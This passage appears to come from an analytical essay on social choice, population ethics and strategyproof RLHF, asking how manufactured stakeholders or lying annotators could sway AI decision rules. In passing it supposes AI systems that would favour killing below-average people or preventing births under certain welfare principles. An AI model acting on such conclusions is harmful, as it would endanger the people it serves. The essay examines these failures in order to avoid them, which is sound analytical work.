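His proof starts from all the electorates that elect only A and all those that elect only B. If several electorates of the first type, added together, contained exactly the same ballots as several of the second, then by reinforcement the combined electorate would have to elect only A and also only B, which is impossible. Since this can never happen, a standard theorem of geometry implies that a flat boundary separates the two types. The boundary gives each ballot a fixed weight, positive if the ballot favours B over A and negative if it favours A over B, and the sum of the weights decides between the two options.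 Continuity settles the cases on the boundary. Neutrality then lets us replace the separate weights for each pair of options with one score per option.

Once points add up, so do copies. If A leads B by L points, and each new ballot v gives B more points than A, then B overtakes A as soon as the number of new ballots k satisfies

$$k>\frac{L}{S_B(v)-S_A(v)}$$

In the earlier Borda example, A led by 20 points and each ballot that ranked A last closed the gap by two, so B needed eleven such ballots to win. Under any scoring rule, except one that always ties all the options, some ballot gives B more points than A, so a finite number of added ballots is always enough for B to overtake A.

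Dropping continuity alone would not prevent this. Young showed that the remaining axioms still allow only scoring rules, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) likewise describes continuity in his theorem as excluding certain tie-breaking mechanisms. Dropping neutrality alone would not help either. As long as every option can win under some set of ballots, Myerson's other axioms still force the rule to compare each pair of options by adding up a fixed weight per ballot.

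### Copying everybody and copying one side

Replication invariance protects against inflated numbers only when everyone's accounts multiply by the same factor. If all hundred people in the example open nine extra accounts each, the count becomes 600 to 400 and A still wins. But if A's supporters have a accounts each and B's have b, B wins when 40b is greater than 60a, which happens when B's supporters have more than one and a half times as many accounts per person.

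Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, builds the same invariance into a model of AI alignment. Developers sample from a population that the model represents as a probability distribution over preferences, so only each opinion's share matters. Qiu proves that on yes-or-no issues, a majority vote over a large enough sample agrees with the population, on average, nearly as much as the best permitted output would. The theorem takes the distribution as given, so if 21 of the 121 people are manufactured, a larger sample only gives a more accurate estimate of the 61 to 60 split.

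### Electing the head-to-head winner

Many theorists reject scoring rules because they can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. This objection is unrelated to manufactured voters. Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists are called Condorcet-consistent, and the maximal lottery behind Nash learning is one of them.

Condorcet-consistent rules must violate reinforcement. Suppose that among six people, two rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. Each option has the same support, so call whichever one the rule picks A. In a separate group of three, two people rank A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B, so A is the Condorcet winner. When the groups merge, C beats both A and B by five votes to four. A Condorcet-consistent rule must then elect C, but reinforcement requires A because A won in both groups. Brandt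 and colleagues used a computer to show that this conflict is unavoidable with eight or more voters, and found a rule that avoids it with up to seven.

Abandoning reinforcement in this way doesn't stop someone who manufactures stakeholders. If n + 1 newcomers with the same favourite join n existing voters, that favourite beats every alternative head to head, so every Condorcet-consistent rule must elect it.

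Condorcet-consistent rules can also violate participation, the property that nobody ever does better by abstaining than by voting sincerely. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner satisfies participation. With three options, some Condorcet-consistent rules do satisfy it.

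Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that the two properties are incompatible from 12 voters onwards. They used a program that checks whether a large set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For four options and up to 11 voters, the program constructed a rule that satisfies both properties, as a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries. The incompatibility also starts at 12 voters for rules that choose by lottery, if joining must never leave a voter worse off, however strongly they prefer one option to another.

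A small example uses the maximin rule, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. Six people rank four options: one ranks them W > X > Z > Y, one Z > Y > W > X, two X > Z > Y > W, and two Y > W > X > Z. Newcomers who sincerely rank the options W > X > Y > Z then join. The table gives each option's worst result.

| Option | Six people | One newcomer | Three newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
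| W | 1–5 against Y | 2–5 against Y | 4–5 against Y |
| X | 2–4 against W | 2–5 against W | 2–7 against W |
| Y | 2–4 against Z | 3–4 against X and Z | 3–6 against X |
| Z | 1–5 against X | 1–6 against X | 1–8 against X |

X and Y tie among the original six voters, and an alphabetical tie-break elects X. If one newcomer who prefers X to Y then votes, Y wins, so the newcomer would have done better by not voting. Breaking the tie in favour of Y would create the same problem for a newcomer who ranks Z, Y, X, W, because their ballot would elect X.

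The failure of participation hurts a single honest voter, but it is hardly an obstacle to someone who can manufacture voters, because three newcomers with the same ranking get W, their first choice. Under a rule that satisfies participation, such as a scoring rule that never gives more points to a lower-ranked option, each extra copy of the manufacturer's sincere ballot leaves them at least as well off.

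### Rules that depend only on which opinions are present

A rule could instead depend only on which ballots were cast, not on how many people cast each one, so duplicates would have no effect. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) prove in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* that every single-winner rule has this property if it satisfies participation and nobody can gain by repeating their own ballot.

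Two examples come from earlier work. One, from a family of rules that Vincent Conitzer identified in 2008, draws two options at random and picks the one everybody prefers, or tosses a coin if people disagree. The other chooses a set of items, such as the topics a content filter should block. An item needs either one vote or everyone's vote to be chosen, depending on the quota the designers set for it.

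When A and B are the only options, Conitzer's rule decides by coin toss for the 60/40 electorate. Adding 21 supporters of B, or a million, changes nothing, because both opinions were already present. However, the rule also decides by coin toss when 99 people favour A and one favours B. On average, only 50 of those 100 people get the option they want, compared with 99 under majority rule.

Such a rule can still reward a manufactured stakeholder who brings a new opinion. When everyone else favours A, one fake supporter of B halves A's chance, as under the egalitarian rule with rescaled reports. If one vote can block a topic, one false name can block it for everybody.

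A rule that ignores numbers cannot be continuous if it gives A to a group that unanimously wants A and B to a group that unanimously wants B. Continuity would require that enough copies of the A group outvote the B group, and vice versa. But both mixtures contain the same two opinions, so the rule must choose the same outcome for both.

### Which axiom to give up

If the 21 newcomers are fake identities, the axioms are not at fault, and the remedy is to remove the newcomers from the list. The axioms were meant for ballots from separate people, and they give the right answer, 60 to 40, when applied only to the real people.

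If the newcomers are real minds, the case for continuity is much weaker. Continuity was meant to stop a tiny bloc from overturning everyone else's decision, which makes sense when nobody has arranged the size of the majority. But if one person can create the majority, continuity lets that person overturn the decision by making enough copies.

Any rule that resists unlimited copying must give up continuity, but that is not enough. The argument from pairs derived majority rule without using continuity, so the rule must also give up at least one of reinforcement, neutrality and anonymity (unless it can deny a person deciding alone their own choice). The table gives an example of each. In the last row, the hundred original people have one vote each and the j-th newcomer has $0.9^j$ of a vote.

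| Rule | Axiom given up besides continuity | 60 for A, 40 for B | 1 for A, 99 for B | 60 for A, 40 for B, then any number of newcomers for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss unless everyone agrees | Reinforcement | Toss | Toss | Toss |
| A unless everyone wants B | Neutrality | A | A | A |
| Majority vote with shrinking weights for newcomers | Anonymity | A | B | A |

Giving up reinforcement makes the effect of a ballot harder to predict. Myerson shows that under reinforcement, if changing a bloc's ballots in a certain way can help B against A in one situation, the same change never helps A against B in another. Honest voters benefit from knowing which option their ballots will help, but so does a manufacturer.

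Giving up neutrality requires a reason to favour one option. There may be such a reason if A is the safe or existing policy, but the rule in the table lets a single supporter of A block a change that 99 people want.

Of the three rules, only the one with shrinking weights distinguishes 60 supporters from 99 and still withstands any number of newcomers. The newcomers' votes add up to less than nine however many arrive, so B never reaches 49. This makes anonymity the best axiom to give up when the order of arrival is known and most late arrivals are likely to be manufactured. The drawback is that the fiftieth newcomer gets about half a percent of a vote, even if they are an ordinary person who was born later than the rest.

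## Do total, average or critical-level principles remove the reward for adding people?

The rules so far count ballots or reports. An AI system could instead rank outcomes by how well people's lives go in them, including the lives of anyone its choice would create. Population ethics has several principles for doing this, which differ on when an extra life makes an outcome better. If one of them did not rank an outcome higher for containing manufactured stakeholders, it might solve the problem that the voting axioms do not.

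Write $u_i$ for the lifetime welfare of person i and n for the number of people who exist in an outcome. A life at zero is neutral, and a life above zero is worth living. The three best-known principles score an outcome as follows:

$$\text{Total: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \qquad \text{Average: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \qquad \text{Critical level: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - c)$$

Under the critical-level principle, an added life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above the fixed level c. Setting c to zero gives the total principle.

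### Minds that already exist

Suppose every available option contains the same n people. The average is then the total divided by n, and the critical-level score is the total minus nc, where c is the critical level. Dividing every total by the same number, or subtracting the same number from each, doesn't change their order, so all three principles rank the options identically.

In the 60/40 example, adding 21 created minds that want B again makes B win under all three principles. If everyone who gets their preferred policy has one unit of welfare and everyone else has none, the totals are 60 for A and 61 for B, the averages are 0.496 and 0.504, and the scores with a critical level of 2 are −182 and −181. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) compares eight principles and families of principles, all of which give the same ranking when the population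 is fixed.

So the choice between these principles matters only when the options determine who will exist, not once a manufactured stakeholder exists and counts. If the 21 minds do not exist yet, the choice is between A with 100 people and B with 121. B still scores higher on the total principle, by 61 to 60, but A scores higher on the average principle, by 0.60 to 0.50, and on the critical-level principle, by −140 to −181.

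### Creating minds at other people's expense

Now take 100 people with a welfare of 5 each. A proposal would lower each of them to 4 and use the resources to create m minds with welfare w. The total goes from 500 to 400 + mw, so the total principle favours the proposal when

$$mw > 100$$

With a critical level of 2, the score goes from 300 to 200 + m(w − 2), so the condition is

$$m(w-2) > 100$$

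The average goes from 5 to (400 + mw)/(100 + m), which is an improvement when

$$m(w-5) > 100$$

In each case, the left side is the number of minds times the amount by which each mind's welfare exceeds a threshold, which is zero, the critical level or the current average. The right side is the hundred people's combined loss. The table shows how many minds would make the proposal an improvement.

| Welfare of each created mind | Total | Critical level of 2 | Average |
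|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Never | Never |
| 3 | 34 | 101 | Never |
| 6 | 17 | 26 | 101 |
| 10 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| 106 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The critical-level and average principles remove the reward for mass-producing minds whose lives are barely worth living. But enough minds above the threshold can still outweigh any sacrifice. If the proposal lowered the hundred people's welfare to zero, adding 51 minds at welfare 10 would justify it under the total principle, compared with 63 under the critical-level principle and 101 under the average principle.

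### Minds designed to clear the threshold

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a threshold of 2 or 5 would not be a serious obstacle for digital minds, though it might be for humans, whose welfare is hard to raise. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. If so, a designer could give digital minds high welfare by building them with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once.

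Philosophers have proposed restrictions on which preferences contribute to welfare, and some of these might exclude such minds. Many accounts leave out sadistic preferences. Some also leave out unreasonable ones, the standard example being a man's obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. A strict enough version of that test might also exclude the preference about the stars. Other accounts count a preference only if its owner endorses it on reflection, or only if it comes with the right psychology, such as a tendency to feel joy when things go well and stress when they don't.

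Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these restrictions would help much. A designer could add the endorsement and the emotions, or skip the button, give the minds ordinary human wants such as love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources. They argue about what is possible in principle and don't establish how much welfare such a mind would have. But preferences are only one of nine routes they describe. Others include more intense pleasure, a lower cost of living and faster thinking, which would fit many years of experience into one calendar year.

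Putting everyone on a common scale from 0 to 1 does not remove the problem either, because a mind that wants only the button pressed scores 1 as soon as someone presses it. Humans rarely get everything they want. If a hundred humans score 0.5 each and a proposal lowers them to 0.4, adding 21 minds that score 1 makes the proposal an improvement even under the average principle.

A much higher critical level would exclude more designed minds, but it would also apply to humans. At a level of 20, a mind at welfare 10 counts as a loss, and so does every human life at welfare 5. Setting a higher level only for digital minds would violate anonymity, because two lives with the same welfare would then have different value.

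### A threshold that depends on strangers

The average principle's threshold of 5 holds only if the hundred people are the whole population. Suppose that N other people also exist, all at welfare 0, and that the proposal does not affect them. The condition then becomes

$$m\left(w - \frac{500}{N+100}\right) > 100$$

The threshold falls to 0.5 with 900 such people and to 0.0005 with a million, so the average principle gives almost the same verdicts as the total principle. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove the general result in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that, as the unaffected background population grows, the average principle's rankings converge to those of a critical-level principle whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

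They argue that the real background population is enormous. Counting only mammals, they estimate about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past animals, assuming that a hundred billion have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out and that a tenth die and are replaced each year. Most were small and short-lived, so their average lifetime welfare was plausibly close to zero, perhaps slightly below it. These estimates are very rough, but even a number thousands of times smaller would far exceed the living human population.

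This also gives manufacturers an indirect way to influence decisions. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way follows the average principle and everyone in Andromeda the total principle. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof that they had done so. People in the Milky Way would then have to act almost as if they followed the total principle, even though the animals have no vote and no contact with them. The scheme would fail if the universe already contained so many beings that the new ones barely changed the average.

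A defender of the average principle could count only those whom a decision can still affect, which would exclude the long dead. Tarsney and Thomas show that this version can lead one person to create a miserable life just to steer another person's choice, even when both follow the same principle and have the same information. In their example, Anna first creates either a person at welfare 0 who dies before Ben decides, or a person at −1 who lives on into Ben's time. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben counts only the people he might create and picks the single person at 6. If she creates the person at −1, Ben must count that person too, so he picks the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. Anna's decision affects everyone in both cases, so she compares this average of 3.5 with an average of 3 for the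 first case and creates the person at −1.

Averaging over the living can also favor killing people. If fifty people have a welfare of 8 and fifty have 2, the average rises from 5 to 8 when the second group dies. Blackorby and colleagues note that the average principle, when applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing anyone below the average, provided nobody else is affected. They avoid this by applying every principle to complete histories, in which a killing shortens a life but does not remove anyone from the count. An AI system that averaged over its current stakeholder list would lack that safeguard.

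### The case for a fixed critical level

Blackorby and colleagues use a family decision to show why unaffected people should not matter. A parent at welfare 6 has a disabled child at welfare 0. The parent can spend the family's resources on this child, raising the child's welfare to 5, or have a second child, who would reach 6 while the first stays at 0. The ancient mathematician Euclid is part of the population in both cases. If Euclid's welfare was 4, helping the disabled child gives an average of 5, and having the second child gives 4. If Euclid's welfare was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so averaging favors having the second child. It seems absurd that the parent should need to know how Euclid's life went.

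Their axiom of existence independence excludes this. It requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same if we remove people who exist and are equally well off in both. We can add one person to any population at the welfare level that makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Everyone else is unaffected, so the axiom lets us remove them or replace them with a different population. The added person must still make no difference, so the same critical level applies to every population.

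Together with a few standard axioms, including anonymity, existence independence allows only critical-level principles, although these may first transform welfare to give priority to the worst off. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) derives critical-level principles from a related axiom requiring only that the welfare of the dead should not matter. The argument resembles the one for scoring rules in voting, where the reinforcement axiom also lets separate groups be judged separately and leads to a sum.

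Because a critical-level principle is a sum, nothing the Andromedans create far away changes how it ranks the Milky Way's options. But someone who can create minds above the critical level as part of an option can still make that option score higher.

### Repugnant and sadistic conclusions

The total principle's low threshold leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. The larger population need not be huge. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) compares 10 people at welfare 10 with 101 people at welfare 1, whose total is higher by one. Someone who can easily copy minds could exploit this by making many copies whose lives are barely worth living.

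A positive critical level avoids it but implies the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. With a critical level of 2, adding one person at −1 lowers the total value by 3 points, while adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it by 100. The average principle has the same implication. In Sakamoto's example, which starts with ten people at welfare 10, adding one person at −1 gives an average of 9, while adding a hundred people at 1 gives an average of about 1.8.

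Blackorby and colleagues define the sadistic conclusion differently, by comparing populations in which every life is bad with populations in which every life is good. The average principle avoids this version, but principles with a positive critical level imply it. With a critical level of 30, one person at −30 scores −60 and four people at 10 score −80, so the one bad life ranks above the four good ones. They accept this because they consider existence independence more important. They also point out that a principle with a positive critical level would never favour creating the four people if they could be left out.

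That defence assumes that whoever applies the principle controls who is created. If somebody else does, they can use the sadistic conclusion for blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands that the hundred people at welfare 5 give up one unit each, and threatens to create new minds if they refuse. Under the total principle, giving in is better only if the new minds' total welfare would be below −100, as with 101 minds at −1. With a critical level of 2, a threat to create 101 minds at welfare 1 is enough, even though their lives would be worth living. Under the average principle, 34 minds at welfare 1 are enough. A system might still refuse in order to discourage further threats, but in each of these cases the principle ranks giving in above having the threat carried out.

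One response is to replace the critical level with a range. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, examines theories on which adding a life within some interval of welfare is neither better nor worse than not adding it, nor equally good. One way to formalize this is to call an outcome better only if it is better at every critical level in the range. With a range from 0 to 2, creating minds at welfare 1 can't justify a sacrifice, and a threat to create them can't justify a concession. But creating them can still stop the theory from ranking a sacrifice as worse. Lowering the hundred people from 5 to 4 is worse if nothing else happens. If the same proposal also creates 101 minds at welfare 1, it is better at a critical level of 0 and worse at a level of 2, so the theory no longer ranks it as worse overall.

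### Why no principle avoids every bad result

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) that any principle that ranks populations by welfare alone and satisfies three modest conditions must lead to the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or an anti-egalitarian one. The anti-egalitarian conclusion ranks an unequal population above an equal one of the same size, even though the equal one has higher average welfare. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011) he replaced the requirement to avoid it with a weaker one and still derived a contradiction.

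*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a short argument that modest conditions can have large effects. The first condition is that a large enough increase in numbers can always make up for a small drop in everyone's welfare. The second is that, of two perfectly equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. If we start with a population of excellent lives, we can lower everyone's welfare slightly, add enough people to compensate, and repeat until every life is barely worth living. Under these conditions, the final population still counts as better than the original. Someone who profits from adding minds could propose each step separately, so that nobody ever has to approve the overall change.

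Spears and Budolfson go further in *Repugnant conclusions*, proving that every plausible ranking implies some instance of the repugnant conclusion once the comparison may include people whom the choice does not affect, like the million strangers in the average-principle example above. They conclude that avoiding it should not be a central goal of population ethics, because that goal does not help to choose between principles. That may be right for theorists, but a designer still has to ask how easily someone could set up the conditions in which a given principle rewards mass-producing people.

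### Giving extra lives less and less weight

Variable-value principles treat added lives much as the total principle does when the population is small and much as the average principle does when it is large. A simple version multiplies average welfare by a function g(n) that rises with population size but never passes a ceiling. With g(n) = n/(n + 100), the hundred people at welfare 5 score 2.5, and the proposal to lower them to 4 and create m minds is an improvement when

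$$m(w-2.5) > 100$$

The threshold lies halfway between those of the total and average principles. If the population started with 9,900 people at welfare 5, the threshold would be 4.95. Tarsney and Thomas show that variable-value principles also converge to a critical-level principle when the background population is large. The ceiling on g(n) limits how much value population size alone can add, but creating minds that are better off than everyone else still raises the average.

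Rank discounting puts a firmer limit on added lives. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, line people up from worst off to best off and give each a smaller weight than the one before. If $u_{[r]}$ is the welfare of the person at rank r, the value of an outcome, in its simplest form, is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{n} \beta^{r}\,(u_{[r]} - c), \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Consider a population of k identical lives at welfare z, with c set to zero. Its value is

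$$z\,(\beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^k) = z\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta^k)}{1-\beta} < z\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The weights shrink so quickly that their sum never passes a fixed limit. At β = 0.9, any number of lives at welfare z are worth less than 9z in total. A trillion lives at welfare 1 are therefore worth less than 9, whereas ten lives at welfare 10 are worth about 59. This is how the principle avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion for whole populations, because lives just below a positive critical level can lower the total value by only a limited amount, however many there are.

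At β = 0.9, the hundred people at welfare 5 are worth about 45, and reducing their welfare to 4 lowers that by 9. Created minds who are better off than the hundred rank after them, where the remaining weights add up to only 0.00024. An unlimited number of minds at welfare 1,000 would therefore add less than a quarter of a point, and the proposal fails. It also fails if the created minds are at or below 4, since the whole population would then be worth at most 36. The reward for adding people nearly disappears at β = 0.9, but at β = 0.99 the weights fall so slowly that 34 minds at welfare 6 are enough for the proposal to succeed, compared with 17 under the total principle.

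The drawback of a low β is that most ordinary people hardly count either. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) describes a large population where the 99% ranked after the first million have almost no weight, so a small gain for the worst-off person would justify a large sacrifice from all of them. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, defend the principle as a middle way between letting one worst-off person decide everything and letting any number of better-off people do so.

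Manufacturers can also exploit the same weights by creating minds with the lowest welfare instead of the highest. Suppose m new minds already exist, with welfare 0 under policy A and 1 under policy B, while the original hundred have 5 under A and 4 under B. The total principle favours B only if there are at least 101 new minds. Under rank discounting with β = 0.9, seven are enough, because they receive the seven largest weights and reduce everyone else's by more than half. Rank discounting therefore limits the influence gained by adding minds only when those minds are well off, and anyone with bad enough motives can create badly off minds instead.

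Rank discounting also gives odd results in a large world. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the background grows, the principle comes to treat the highest welfare level in the background as its critical level. Adding an excellent life can then make things worse merely because many slightly better lives already exist. They call this the snobbish conclusion and write that it "seems crazy to us". It would be a more serious flaw here, because a blackmailer could threaten to create excellent lives.

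Sakamoto constructs a principle that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying anonymity, continuity and a preference for equality. The principle adds two terms together. The first is a total of transformed welfare, kept below a ceiling. The second is a kind of geometric mean, which is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. For a hundred people at welfare 5, the second term is 5, and adding a single mind at welfare 0 reduces it to 0. If the first term is already near its ceiling, a blackmailer could make paying the better outcome by threatening to create just one such mind.

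### Counting only people who already exist

Another approach is to deny that a person's future happiness is a reason to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to existing people. The proposal to lower the hundred people from 5 to 4 then fails because it makes all of them worse off, no matter how many minds it creates or how happy those minds would be.

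The strict person-affecting view removes the reward for creating minds as part of an option, but a manufacturer can still gain by creating them beforehand. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the complications that come from person-affecting principles disappear once the new minds exist. A manufacturer could therefore first create the minds without making anyone worse off, which the strict view permits, and then propose moving resources to them from the hundred people. By then the minds are existing people with a full claim. Anyone who foresees this proposal has reason to prevent the minds from being created, since the hundred will lose by it, but that helps only if they control who is created.

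The strict view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and perhaps a reason not to if it is costly for people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom expect that most people would reject the view for this reason, and that a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight, may appeal to more of them. But extra weight only raises the total welfare the new minds must have. If the hundred people's losses count ten times as much, the total principle's condition changes from mw > 100 to mw > 1,000, and someone who can make 101 minds at welfare 1 can probably make 1,001.

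Another, asymmetric version gives us no reason to create happy lives but strong reasons to avoid creating miserable ones. That fits many people's intuitions about having children, but it also means a threat to create suffering minds remains fully effective. Some asymmetric views require the future as a whole to contain more good than bad, so they can favour creating very happy minds to offset the suffering of others. No person-affecting view limits the gains from making an existing digital mind happier or faster, since those gains go to someone who already exists.

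The button-minds example also raises the possibility that a satisfied preference adds nothing that was missing before. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended this view in 1998. Knutsson (2024) quotes his comparison with a barrel of water that is full to the rim, which you can make less full by taking out a glass but cannot make fuller. On this view, a person with every preference satisfied is neutral and each frustrated preference makes things worse, so creating a mind that wants a red button pressed, and then pressing it, achieves nothing.

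The main objection to Fehige's view is that it makes creating any real life at best neutral and usually bad. In his words, "nothing can be better than an empty world". Many philosophers regard that as a refutation. Knutsson accepts the conclusion and replies that finding it implausible is hardly an argument against it. He also rejects most of Arrhenius's theorems, because they assume that making happy people happier can outweigh someone else's misery. The two sides disagree about basic judgements, and neither has an argument that should persuade the other. In practice, an AI system that aimed only to minimise frustrated preferences would have a reason to prevent people from being born.

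Even Fehige's view does not protect against manufactured stakeholders once they exist. It counts against creating the 21 extra supporters of B, because keeping the original hundred and choosing A frustrates 40 people's preferences, while creating the 21 and choosing B frustrates 60. But once the 21 exist, A frustrates 61 people and B frustrates 60, so B wins.

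## Can any rule stop people from lying or voting under many names?

Counting ballots and adding up welfare both reward people for adding stakeholders. Another approach is to look for rules under which no one can gain by misreporting their preferences or voting under several names. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about such rules, first for lying and later for extra names. Most of these theorems show that very few rules qualify, and that the ones that do have serious faults.

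### Lying when the electorate is fixed

Under majority rule with two options, lying is pointless, because a supporter of B who votes for A can only help A. With three options, lying can help the liar. In the earlier Borda example, where A leads B by 20 points, each of B's forty supporters can take a point away from A by ranking A below C, their true last choice. If 21 of them do this, B wins.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that replacing Borda with a better rule would not solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s. It covers every rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. As Gibbard restates it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), any such rule is manipulable, dictatorial, or limited to at most two possible winners. A rule is manipulable if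 some voter can, in at least one situation, get a result they prefer by lying. It is dictatorial if one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order.

A short proof for two voters, Clara and David, starts by supposing that the rule is strategyproof and that x, y and z can each win. Once Clara has voted, David's ballot decides among the options still open to him, which form his menu. The rule must give him his favourite item on the menu, or he would lie to get it. Clara's first choice is always on the menu. Some pair of ballots elects it, and if David cast his ballot from that pair and Clara's honest ballot didn't elect her first choice, she would lie by casting the other ballot in the pair. The rest of her ranking cannot affect the menu. Suppose z were on the menu under one of her rankings with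 x on top, but not under another. If David wanted z most and x second, the first ranking would elect z and the second would elect x, so if the first were her true ranking, she would lie by submitting the second.

Suppose Clara ranks x, z, y, David ranks z, y, x, and his menu contains y but not z. Then y wins. If Clara pretends that z is her first choice, z joins the menu and wins, which she prefers. A strategyproof rule cannot allow this, so David's menu must contain either Clara's first choice alone or every option. Clara is the dictator in the first case and David in the second. The rule cannot switch between these cases either. If the menu were x alone when Clara names x, but everything when she names y, then a Clara who ranks y, x, z would gain by naming x whenever David wanted z.

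### Letting chance decide

In the 1977 paper, Gibbard allows the rule to use chance. Voters still submit rankings, but the rule now gives each option a probability. A voter gains by lying if the false ranking raises their expected utility, for some set of utilities that fits their true ranking. Gibbard proves that under every strategyproof rule of this kind, the probability of option x given the ballots P has the form

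$$d(x,P) = a_1 d_1(x,P) + \dots + a_m d_m(x,P)$$

where the weights $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are positive, add up to 1 and do not depend on the ballots. Each $d_t$ is a simpler rule that either ignores every ballot except one fixed voter's or lets only two fixed options win.

Random dictatorship has this form. So does another of Gibbard's examples, which picks two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. He calls these examples "unattractive", and the second shows why. If there are four options and everyone ranks C and D below A and B, the draw produces C and D one time in six, and one of them wins even though everyone prefers both A and B.

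Suppose we also require that an option never wins if there is another option that everyone ranks above it. With at least three options, the only rules left are lotteries over dictatorships. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter is equally likely to be the dictator, and the rule is called random dictatorship.

Random dictatorship can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two people each get 10 from their own favourite, 0 from the other person's favourite and 9 from a third option. Random dictatorship gives each of them 5 on average, while the third option would give each of them 9. Gibbard proves that with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that always avoid this kind of loss have a single fixed dictator.

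The formula for strategyproof lotteries applies only when voters rank the options without ties. Gibbard describes a rule under which a dictator who is indifferent between several favourites leaves the choice to a "prime henchman". This rule is strategyproof but does not fit the formula. Allowing ties does little to avoid its restrictions, though, because the formula still applies whenever no voter is indifferent.

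### Annotators who lie during training

RLHF looks different from an election because annotators compare pairs of responses and the developers fit a model to the results. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the same difficulty arises. In their model, each of k annotators values a response y according to

$$r_i(y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(y)$$

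where φ(y) is a list of the response's features and $\theta_i$ holds the weights that annotator i gives them. Each annotator labels n pairs with some random noise. A strategic annotator labels them as if their weights were different. The developers want a model that maximises the annotators' average reward.

One of the paper's examples has two annotators and two responses. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature and the second annotator only about the second. If both are honest, a has a total reward of 1 and b has 3/4, so the model learns to produce a. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as the other annotator likes it. Their stated preferences about that feature then cancel out, and b beats a by 3/4 to 1/2. The liar's real reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the honest annotator's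 reward falls from 1/2 to 0.

Lying works against a method that fits each annotator's weights and maximises a cautious estimate of the annotators' average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one liar can reduce the true average almost to zero by overstating a preference for a feature nobody cares about. MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, is not strategyproof either.

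They also turn training problems into elections and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k annotators, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in some cases. Suppose each of a hundred annotators has a favorite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise response is worth 0.99 to all of them. A dictatorship, whether fixed or random, picks somebody's favorite, for an average reward of 0.01. This is a worst case, and real annotators usually have more in common. But collecting more labels does not help, because the loss comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating what people want.

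To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's labels alone.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the annotator is reporting.
3. Pick one point from each region and take the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
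4. Choose the model behaviour whose worst-case value over that set is highest.

Using the median removes the reward for exaggeration. If the median weight on a feature is 0.3, an annotator whose true weight is 0.8 could report 80 without changing the median. This works only if the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The two-response example violates this condition because the only way to avoid the second feature is to choose b, which also has more of the first.

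Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i gains no more from lying than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

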